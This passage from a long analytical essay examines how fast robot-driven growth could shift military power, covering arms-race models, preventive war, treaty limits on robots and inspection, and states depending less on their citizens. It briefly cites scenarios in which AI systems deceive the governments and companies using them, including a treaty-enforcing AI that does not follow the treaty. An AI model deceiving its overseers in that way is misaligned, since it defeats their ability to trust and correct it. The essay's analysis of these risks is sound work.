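Here t is time and k is a constant that sets how fast growth accelerates. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and the other at 40, with no trade or copying between them. When the first has grown tenfold to 600, the second has grown only 2.5-fold to 100, so the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. When the larger economy reaches 6,000, its share is 98%.

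This result depends on starting with more than half of world output. The United States produces only about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought suggests two ways to get above half. The United States could form a bloc with its allies, since together they already produce more than that. Alternatively, its own share could rise quickly if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%.

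Cutting off trade would reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. Forethought gives an example in which output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere. A country with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. A government might accept that loss in return for lasting dominance. But other countries' output might fall less if they kept trading with each other.

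Copying is a harder problem for the leading country. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn large profits by directing them, so many of the first advanced robots might come from German or Japanese factories. The US government could ban American companies from selling AI services to foreign factories, but those companies would lose business. Even with a ban, rivals could take apart and copy any robot they managed to buy. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

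A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks to become much rarer because, if AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is more convincing for software than for weapons. FPV drones were common on both sides within about three years, and neither army can stop the other from collecting the wreckage.

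Industry in space could be another route to dominance, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If the leading country could claim most of the solar system's resources, a modest lead on Earth could become permanent. Forethought is unsure whether the first country to arrive could keep others out.

### Whether a production lead would be decisive

Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead. In a conventional war, the leading country might win by producing more tanks and drones. To gain a decisive advantage, it would also have to remove its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which depends on how many of those weapons survive an attack and get through defenses.

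The American surrender in Dean's slow branch depends on missile defence of this kind. Mass production makes it more plausible than it first appears. Suppose a rival launches N warheads, the defender fires k interceptors at each, and each interceptor misses with probability q. If misses are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is:

(1 − q^k)^N

If a country faced 200 warheads and each of its interceptors had a 20% chance of missing, firing two at each warhead would let eight through on average. Firing seven at each, or 1,400 in total, would give a 99.7% chance of stopping them all. A country that could make millions of interceptors could easily fire seven at each warhead, even if its rival built many more warheads.

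Ukraine has shown that industry can scale up air defence quickly. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, the country made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and increased its production capacity eightfold. Some cost less than $2,000 each and can bring down Russia's Geran attack drones. But a Geran is much slower than the warhead of an intercontinental missile, which travels several kilometres a second and may arrive among decoys.

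The calculation is weak because interceptors may not fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that decoys fool all of them, or that the rival disables the radar network, adding interceptors cannot reduce the risk of failure below 5%. The leader also could not safely test its defences against a full attack.

A country losing an industrial race could also threaten the leader without using missiles. It could hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container and send it to one of the leader's ports, or threaten to release an engineered disease. The leader would have to block every such route to make these threats worthless, because the losing country would need only one to work. The losing country might therefore do better to spend its remaining time on a few weapons of this kind than on trying to match the leader's factories.

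North Korea has already deterred a much stronger opponent with an older weapon, artillery. In 1994 the United States considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities. It had an enormous advantage in industry and conventional forces, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, the South Korean capital, so the two governments negotiated an agreement instead. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

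Better technology could change this balance more than larger numbers of existing weapons would. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could give a country a 30-year technological lead. Countries have historically doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy twice the size would often have been decades more advanced. That comparison doesn't work for an economy like Binder's, which grows by copying its existing factories and could double in size without any new weapon designs.

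The argument is stronger if AI also speeds up research. If weapons research ran ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of research at today's pace. New ways to find submarines or hidden missile launchers might then make a surprise attack possible. But armed forces would still have to test new weapons, train with them and connect them to existing radars and command systems. Simulations could shorten some of this work, but the leading country would need great confidence in them before risking its cities in an attack.

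The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to force the Soviet Union to surrender. In another Forethought podcast episode, about whether control of space could break nuclear deterrence, the guest expects the United States to build that capability but not use it. A government with a decisive advantage may be unwilling to use it, and its rival may catch up in the meantime.

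### Factories and data centres as targets

Factories are also vulnerable to attack. Ukraine's long-range drones can fly more than 2,000 kilometres and have disabled about 20% of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. In one week in October 2026, drones hit three of the six Russian data centres owned by the technology company Yandex. Two shut down completely, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). One of these reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. Yandex said several sections of the third data centre were "completely disabled" (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026).

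A fast-growing economy could replace ordinary losses quickly. If its industry would otherwise double every year, an enemy that destroyed a fifth of it annually would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to about 18. The enemy would have to destroy half of the industry every year to stop its growth.

Attacks on a few essential sites could do much more damage. If the robots depended on AI running in a few data centres, disabling those centres could stop undamaged factories. So could disabling power stations or large transformers. The leader could spread out its computing, protect it with interceptors or put more of it inside the robots, but each of these would use resources that could otherwise build more factories.

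Russia's nuclear weapons have not prevented these attacks, even though Ukraine has none. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion that threatens a country's survival without deterring strikes on its refineries or data centres. A country that leads in industrial output might therefore be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to surrender or to stop that rival from slowing its growth with such strikes.

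## How military rivalry feeds back into robot production

A government that fears a rival's factories can respond by building more of its own. It can waive planning rules, subsidise robot manufacturers and hold down consumption so that more output goes into new capacity. Its industry then grows faster, which gives the rival more to fear. Two governments that refuse to fall behind could start this loop even without the deceptive AI advisers described in *AI 2027*.

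Rivalry speeds up robot production only if governments cut consumption by more than they raise weapons spending. Suppose a country's industry would double in 12 months if it reinvested all its net output. The country consumes 40%, spends 10% on weapons and reinvests the other half, so its industry doubles in 24 months. Fearing a rival, the government then halves consumption. If it splits the saving equally between weapons and factories, reinvestment rises to 60% and the doubling time falls to 20 months. But if it raises weapons spending to 35%, reinvestment falls to 45% and doubling takes almost 27 months.

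Waiving rules can speed up growth without cutting consumption, because new factories start producing sooner. In the simple economy that makes only machines and materials, shortening the wait for new capital from two years to six months would speed up growth about as much as raising reinvestment from 60% to 100%.

### Robot policy in China and the United States

China's government already treats robots as a national priority. Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over five years than factories in all other countries combined, according to MERICS. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* cites a Reuters review that found Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoids and related technologies. Government purchases of humanoids and associated systems rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million yuan (roughly $30 million) in 2024. In January 2026,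 eight government departments called for pilot factories and robot training grounds. The five-year plan that China adopted in March includes robot training on a national scale, according to *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*.

The same government has also urged caution. *Beijing warns robot makers about moving too fast* (Tobin and Wu, 2025) describes a state betting on robots for economic growth even though they can't do much yet.

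American policy is less developed. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *National Robotics Strategy* (2025), a think tank's memo to the president, cites economic growth and national security in calling for national goals, faster adoption and a robotics industry that does not depend on other countries. The Commerce Department has investigated whether robot imports threaten national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautioned in a submission to that investigation that forecasts of a huge robot market are speculative. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022.

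Some of these measures could slow robot production. If the United States taxed or blocked Chinese parts, its manufacturers would have to buy more expensive ones until other suppliers expanded. Limits on chip sales make it harder for China to train and run the AI that would control its robots.

The subsidies are weak evidence that the security loop has started, because governments also support industries to create jobs and exports. The purchases are also small. $30 million would buy fewer than 900 robots at $35,000 each, which is what the parts in a Chinese humanoid cost. The evidence would be stronger if a government raised its spending or suspended building rules soon after a rival expanded production, and cited the rival as its reason.

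### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews his best-known model, which follows the arms of two hostile countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + u

dy/dt = lx − by + v

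The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country adds to its arms. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", meaning the burden of a country's own arms. The terms u and v stand for grievances that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

The race settles at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the burdens outweigh the reactions. If ab is smaller, both arsenals can keep growing without limit. For two identical countries, the race settles if a is greater than k. For example, if k is 0.3, a is 0.5 and u is 1, each country's arms level off at 5. If a is only 0.2, they never level off and eventually grow by about 10% a year.

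Fast economic growth could make a stable race unstable. An arsenal that strains a small economy is a light burden on an economy eight times the size. Suppose *a* starts at 0.8 and halves each time output doubles, while *k* stays at 0.3. If output doubles every year, *a* falls below *k* after 17 months, and the race becomes unstable even though neither country has become more hostile.

But fast growth also means that each weapon built now takes away more future production. When industry doubles every year, putting one unit of output into weapons today leaves industrial capacity eight units smaller in three years. A government that plans that far ahead may therefore find weapons a heavier burden than it would in a slow economy. One that expects a war next year will care much less about lost growth. The effect of growth on a and b depends partly on how soon governments expect to fight.

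The model has another weakness when machines become cheaper to make as production rises. Smith describes Brito and Intriligator's argument that Richardson's framework no longer fits military technologies with increasing returns, where a larger effort yields more for each unit spent. Such a race can settle at several different levels of armament, and an arms-control agreement might move both countries from a high level to a low one. The country that is behind also has a reason to choose different weapons instead of trying to match the leader's.

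### How well the model fits, and whether arms races lead to war

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of Europe's two main alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable arms race. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressure from a country's own arms industry, or because both sides fear a third country, so the growth alone cannot show that the two alliances were reacting to each other.

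Later researchers estimated the reactions directly, with modest success. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations linking two countries' military spending. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most pairs from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Results also change with the exchange rate and the other factors that researchers include. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They help show how a race could run out of control, but they are a poor basis for forecasting how many weapons a robot economy would build.

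The evidence that arms races cause wars is mixed. Diehl (2020), in *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong)*, reports Richardson's finding that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Historians may have missed some of these races. The count leaves out arms races that ended peacefully, so it can't be used to estimate how often a race leads to war. Later researchers treat arms races as one of several conditions, along with territorial disputes and long rivalries, that make war more likely. At least one set of findings suggests that nuclear weapons reduce the danger.

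Richardson thought arms races were most dangerous when they kept speeding up. Diehl notes that later researchers have mostly measured how fast arms grow each year and paid little attention to whether that rate is rising. This gap matters for a robot boom because growth would accelerate at the start. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. If military production followed the same path, and if Richardson was right about acceleration, the early years could be more dangerous than a later period of faster but steady growth.

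### Stronger now, weaker later

The choice between factories and weapons could itself create a reason for war, as a simple example shows. States A and B each start with a yearly output of 1, and each state's industry would double every year if it reinvested everything. A spends 30% of its net output on weapons, B spends 10%, and both reinvest the rest.

| After three years | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
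| Doubling time of industry | 17 months | 13 months |
| Yearly output | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Weapons built, in years of starting output | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A has more than twice as many weapons, but B's industry is 1.5 times as large. If both kept to the same shares, B would need almost ten years from the start to match A's arsenal. If both switched entirely to weapons after the third year, B would catch up in about six months. A is therefore stronger now but can expect to be weaker soon. This is the classic motive for a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from overtaking it.

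The motive alone does not explain why the two would fight, because war destroys things they could otherwise have shared, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why states might still fail to agree: they may hide their strength or intentions, they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that the second reason is a case of the third, because states could agree to settle an indivisible dispute by other means if they could rely on each other to accept the result.

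In the example, B could offer A generous terms in return for peace. But B will have less reason to honour them once it is stronger, and no higher authority can force it to. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides may want a binding promise but have no way to make one.

Powell gives a condition for when this leads to war. Let Δ be the drop in the declining state's chance of winning if it waits, and d the fraction of the disputed value that war would destroy. If governments care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to attack when:

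Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. A would have a 70% chance if it attacked after three years. If it waited another year while both sides put all their output into weapons, its chance would fall to 46%. Given that drop, A would prefer war if fighting destroyed less than about 19% of what is at stake.

If war destroyed 10%, A could expect to gain 63% of the total by attacking now (70% of the remaining 90%). A year later, B could secure almost half by fighting, so it would never agree to leave A with much more than half. A would therefore do better to attack now. If war destroyed 30%, A could expect only 49% from attacking, while B could credibly promise to leave it up to 62%, so the two could settle peacefully.

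Converting factories would be harder for B than it is in the example, and a real government would be far less certain about its chances. A could also raise its own reinvestment share instead of attacking. War between nuclear-armed states could destroy much more than 19% of what they were fighting over, which greatly weakens the motive for a full-scale attack. That danger would deter limited strikes on data centres or power stations less.

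An advantage to striking first can also make war attractive, even if neither side is growing faster. If attacking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, then under Powell's condition for this case, war is attractive when it would destroy less than about 17% of what is at stake. A robot economy that depended on a few data centres might create such an advantage.

Powell also writes that a state might fight, even if it isn't falling behind, because deterring its rival forever would cost too much. In his model, at least one side prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of the two countries' combined resources than they spend on arms each year. A and B start by spending 20%. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. He considered whether the United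 States might have to start a war at the best moment, but it never did, so a government may decide against preventive war even when it sees a strong case for it.

Advanced AI could make countries' promises even harder to trust. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage. Other countries could not then punish it for breaking earlier treaties. A promise to share the benefits of a robot economy would therefore be most doubtful when the country making it was about to gain that advantage.

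### Limits on robots

Powell's condition suggests that governments could make war less attractive by limiting how fast either side's industry grows, which would slow the shift in power. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger of growth without such limits with an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If the two start equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years.

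*AI 2040: Plan A* would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that both sides could inspect. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes terms that would limit growth in robot and computing production to fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States could have 80 million robots, and companies would pay around $200,000 for a permit to add one more.

This is a loose limit. It allows twice as many American robots as Dean's scenario has in the same year, and about five times as many as it would take to match the working hours of everyone in America's manual occupations. If the limit rose fourfold every year, it would pass 20 billion robots by 2036. The agreement would restrain the race mainly by keeping the two sides growing at the same pace.

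A permit that lasted only as long as the robot would raise the cost of Binder's $30,000 machine from about $2.40 an hour to $9, still below the $13 that the lowest-paid American labourers earn. The reviewer expects permits to cost more than $200,000. At today's wages, a company might pay up to about $320,000 for a permit to replace even $13-an-hour labour around the clock. But with 80 million robots at work, wages might be much lower, which would make permits worth less.

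Agreeing on each country's starting limit could be harder than agreeing on the growth rate, because if both totals grow fourfold a year, the ratio between them stays the same. In Dean's scenario, China has five times as many robots as America in 2032, and a limit based on existing numbers would preserve that lead. A limit based on population would reduce it only to about four to one. The reviewer sees no obvious compromise and suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. That would make the first deal easier to reach, but it would give each side a reason to build as many robots as it could before the limit took effect.

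As with a robot tax, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a robot. If a treaty counted only humanoids, a country could build automated excavators and machine tools instead. Limits on total energy use or machinery output would be harder to avoid, but they would also restrict industries unrelated to the rivalry.

A country that accepts a smaller robot quota will be in a weaker position at the next negotiation. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which such concessions do not cause war as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump can. Small, frequent changes to the quotas would therefore be safer than a large revision every five years.

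Other proposals would limit AI instead of robots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. If these restrictions kept AI from becoming good enough to run factories, they would also prevent the robot race. They would do less if existing AI could direct robots well, because countries could keep building robots without training a larger model. RAND finds no straightforward way to regulate risky combinations of advanced AI and robots while protecting economic competitiveness.

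### How governments could check for cheating

Plan A relies mainly on tracking AI chips, which only a few companies can make. The two countries would share control of new supplies, trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that each could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* acknowledges that the plan would become riskier and more expensive if that work took longer.

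Inspectors could also look for undeclared robots by tracking chips, since robots need computing for control. They could count deliveries of reducers and other specialised parts. But ordinary industries also use motors and gears, and many more companies can make them than can make advanced chips, so a few thousand hidden robots might be impossible to find.

A secret robot industry would become easier to detect as it grew. Suppose a country hides 1% of its robots and their number doubles every year relative to the declared total. The hidden robots would take more than six years to equal the declared ones, and by then they would need enormous factories and power supplies. Hidden AI is more dangerous in this respect, because better software could make it far more capable without new buildings.

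A country could also prepare to break the agreement without hiding anything, by keeping car factories that it was ready to convert. Denain and Rivière think converting the whole American car industry might take 6 to 10 months. Inspectors would know about the factories but not whether the government intended to convert them. Limits would therefore have to leave each side enough time to respond if the other began converting its factories rapidly.

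*Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. It gives such a project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's research post objected that China would benefit even if the project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed America down. That is a good reason for China to sign the agreement but a weak reason to cheat, because discovery could end the agreement and its limits on America.

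### Enforcement

Inspectors can report a violation, but governments have to decide how to respond. *Is It Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how to monitor computing but has no procedures for making decisions. If inspectors found 50,000 undeclared robots, for instance, the two countries would need to have already agreed on who could call it a violation and what penalty would follow. Without such rules, a small dispute could end the agreement.

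Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions but less power to redirect its industry quickly. Friedman argues that the plan relies on each country having the strengths of both systems. Robot limits would severely test both governments, because inspectors would need access to ordinary factories as well as data centres.

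Arms-control agreements have also ended when relations worsened. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. If a robot agreement collapsed after several years of fourfold growth, both sides would have far more robots available for military production than when they signed it. Tom Davidson has made a similar criticism of the plan's growing stock of computing power, which he calls "dry tinder". *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the delay would also give researchers time to make AI safer. That is a reasonable answer to the danger of losing control of AI, but safer AI would not stop governments from using their robots to make weapons.

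Besides threatening each other's computing power, the two sides in Plan A could bomb robots or have them destroy themselves if the agreement broke down, although the reviewer questions how reliable this would be. A self-destruct system could make war more likely, because a country that could hack its rival's system and disable millions of robots at once would gain a large advantage by striking first.

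AI might eventually enforce promises that governments cannot be trusted to keep. *Freeing Thucydides* applies Fearon's and Powell's work to this possibility. In *AI 2027*, the shared AI that ends the arms race gradually replaces the older AIs. If one country broke the agreement when 30% of its computing power had switched to the new AI, it would have to fight that 30% as well as its rival. This works only if the new AI follows the treaty, which in the story it does not. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects AI to be weak at enforcement when the agreement begins, so governments would have to rely on inspectors and threats of retaliation for the first years.

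## What states need from workers and soldiers

Whether a government joins a robot race or accepts limits depends partly on how much it has to listen to its citizens. Modern governments have had practical reasons to listen because they needed people's taxes and military service. Robots could reduce both needs. But people who lose their jobs can still vote and protest, and they may slow the adoption of robots while the government still depends on its citizens.

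### Why a state might need its people less

Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them accountable. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on income from a resource, instead of taxes on its citizens, a rentier state. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

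Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays, explains the danger in terms of returns on investment. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, another school would bring in no extra money. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

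Foreign rivalry could make governments even less generous. A country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income would have less to reinvest, so it might fall behind one that did not.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, adds that soldiers and police officers come from the population, so they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Replacing them with machines that obeyed every order would remove that check. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to draft those laws and to explain what existing ones mean. Nobody would have to plan this, since each step could look like a way to save money or keep up with a rival.

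Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the usual remedy for lost wages, in which the state pays people out of AI profits, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The Citizen's Dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A* would put most Americans in that position.

### Soldiers, votes and taxes on the rich

Past technologies have changed how many soldiers states need. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew after 1859, when railways first played a major part in combat, because trains could move and feed millions of men. They shrank after about 1970, as missiles and precise guidance reduced the need for infantry, although the evidence for this link is weaker. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, had no clear effect on army size across the 13 countries.

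*The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, uses data since the Napoleonic Wars and finds that governments that conscripted men were more likely to let them vote. They caution that the overall relationship between conscription and democracy is more complicated than people commonly believe. One explanation for the finding is a bargain in which men receive the vote in return for service. In the United States in the 1860s, for example, immigrants who formally declared their intention to become citizens could gain the vote but also became liable for conscription.

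*Democracy and International Conflict* gives another military reason for sharing power. Poorer citizens pay a smaller share of the taxes that fund weapons, so they may choose to arm more heavily than the rich would. An elite that lets them decide makes its country a more formidable opponent. On this account, wider voting rights can intensify an arms race. Displaced workers might behave differently, because military spending would compete with their benefits for the same tax revenue.

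The evidence that fear of revolution widened voting rights is at least as strong as the evidence that war did. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) examined Europe from 1820 to 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government was likely to feel. They found robust evidence that this threat led to extensions of the vote, and some evidence that war did. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), which uses data from around the world, also concludes that poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions, but it attributes women's suffrage mainly to electoral considerations.

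If governments made concessions to citizens mainly because they feared revolt, automating the police could matter more than automating the army. A government with robot factories and robot missiles would still have to worry about a crowd outside parliament if human officers might refuse to disperse it.

Mass armies seem to have done more than votes to raise taxes on the rich. In advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, compared with a rise from 10% to 17% in those that didn't. These figures come from Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich*, which Hemel reviews in *Taxation as Compensation*. The book finds no significant rise in top rates in the decade after countries gave all men the vote. Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) found little evidence that wider suffrage explained inheritance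 taxes either. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax, in research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

Researchers disagree about why mobilisation had this effect. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) emphasises fairness: a state that conscripts young men to risk their lives can more easily justify taxing the rich. Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more, because the army needed soldiers and most of them weren't rich. Neither account easily explains why America's top income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War.

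The two explanations lead to different expectations about robots. If bargaining power was decisive, people whom neither the army nor the factories needed would have little to bargain with. If fairness was decisive, voters could look for a new argument, for instance that companies given subsidies and exemptions from building rules to beat China owe the public a share of their profits.

Governments might put growth ahead of even a strong fairness argument. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* examines 20 developed economies and finds some evidence that countries where war had severely damaged factories and equipment raised taxes on the rich much less, because they wanted owners to rebuild. A government racing to build robots would have a similar reason to keep taxes low on factory owners.

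Since 1970, the great powers have needed fewer soldiers, and the United States ended conscription in 1973, but democracies have not taken the vote away from people they no longer conscript. Over the same period, America's top income tax rate has fallen from about 70% to 37%. Voting rights seem to last longer than heavy taxes on the rich once the original military need has gone. But these governments still depended on taxpayers and human police officers, so the period cannot show what would happen if they needed neither.

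Robot armies could also affect decisions about war, because a government that fights with machines puts fewer of its voters' relatives at risk and may face less opposition. Researchers have found some evidence that conscription lowers public support for war, but little evidence that it makes governments less likely to start wars.

### What oil states show

The governments of Oman and Equatorial Guinea used similar incomes from natural resources very differently. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000, and most people remained extremely poor. *The Intelligence Curse* takes these figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue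 that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

That explanation fits the research on voting rights, and it worsens the outlook for people living under automated autocracies. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect most threats early and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings. A ruler who had bought off the public could also return to repression once the danger passed.

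Norway is the best-known counter-example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, yet the country has remained one of the world's most successful democracies. Norway had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil. This fits a finding by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had relatively high levels of democracy did not.

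Today's democracies would have their institutions in place before the robots arrived, which is encouraging. But Norway's government never stopped needing its people. It still conscripts soldiers and gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. Its experience shows that a democracy can manage a large new source of income, but not that it would survive if that source replaced nearly everything citizens contribute.

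### Votes and abundance

People can keep political influence without supplying labour or soldiers. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and don't serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. Their influence comes from their votes and from the support of younger people who expect to retire. Displaced workers could form a much larger group, and workers who feared losing their jobs would have a similar reason to support them.

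This protection lasts only while elections decide who governs and officials carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues think governments would lose less by weakening those institutions if they no longer relied on people's cooperation. That is plausible, but having less to lose doesn't give every government a reason to weaken them. Politicians would still compete for votes, and courts and opposition parties would still have reasons to defend the rules that give them power.

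Abundance would help too, because a fixed level of support shrinks as a share of output as the economy grows. If a basic income costs 10% of output today, it would cost 1.25% after output had doubled three times. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation. Even a government that cared little about unemployed people might then support them to avoid trouble.

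The early years would be harder, because support would still be expensive and rivals would be competing to build factories. Wealth alone also does not make rulers generous. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, could have afforded far better public health than it provided.

### Whether backlash would slow the robots

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In these accounts, people lose influence step by step and hardly resist. Jedlička expects some people to organise, and thinks anticipation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. People whose income depended on the AI industry might form a bloc to defend it against those it had displaced.

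Workers have often resisted new machines, but less often with lasting success. In England, textile workers called Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The direct effects were often short-lived. Few of these workers could vote, and the government sent soldiers against them. Workers today have more options. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Still, Jedlička judges current protests too small to stop the spread of AI.

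The workers with the strongest grievance may not be those whose strikes would be most effective. Office workers could lose their jobs first, and a strike achieves little if the employer already has a replacement. Electricians and builders could halt the construction of robot factories, but their pay would probably be rising at the time. Their interests would move closer to those of office workers once robots could do physical work, but by then a strike would be much less effective. A vote counts whether or not an employer needs the voter, so elections would probably remain a check for longer than strikes.

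Political pressure could also build before job losses become large. Jedlička argues that whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far, but each time they do, they give voters a reason to blame it, even when the real cause was falling sales or a bad business decision. Voters may also reject money as a substitute for work. In a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, more Americans preferred a guaranteed public job than a monthly payment.

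This pressure would slow robots more in some countries than in others. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, which relies largely on voluntary risk management. Jedlička thinks Europe's social protections could reduce the conflict that job losses cause, while China's government could use its control over the economy and public debate to manage both AI and the reaction to it. A country could therefore have strict AI rules without widespread anger among voters.

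The argument from foreign rivalry depends on these differences. Suppose two countries start with equal industry that doubles every 12 months, and public opposition lengthens the doubling time in one of them to 18 months. After three years that country has half as much industry as its rival, and after six years a quarter. Binder adds that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

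In *AI 2027*, the arms race mostly outweighs public opposition. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of the leading AI company and 25% approve. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance to calm the public, then concentrates on the arms race. After a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest AI may be deceiving it, public anger helps push the government to create an oversight committee, which votes on whether to keep using the AI. Two members' votes determine whether the scenario follows its race ending or its slowdown ending. Fear of losing control of AI contributes more to the committee's creation than anger over jobs does.

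Governments could sometimes protect jobs and still keep up with a rival. As Binder notes, a robot economy can grow without replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters. A government could make it hard to dismiss people in offices, schools and hospitals while waiving rules for robot factories in special economic zones. In Dean's scenario, for example, measures discourage companies from replacing workers with AI, while the AI companies win exemptions from other rules. Public backlash could therefore save many jobs without doing much to slow the production of robots or weapons.
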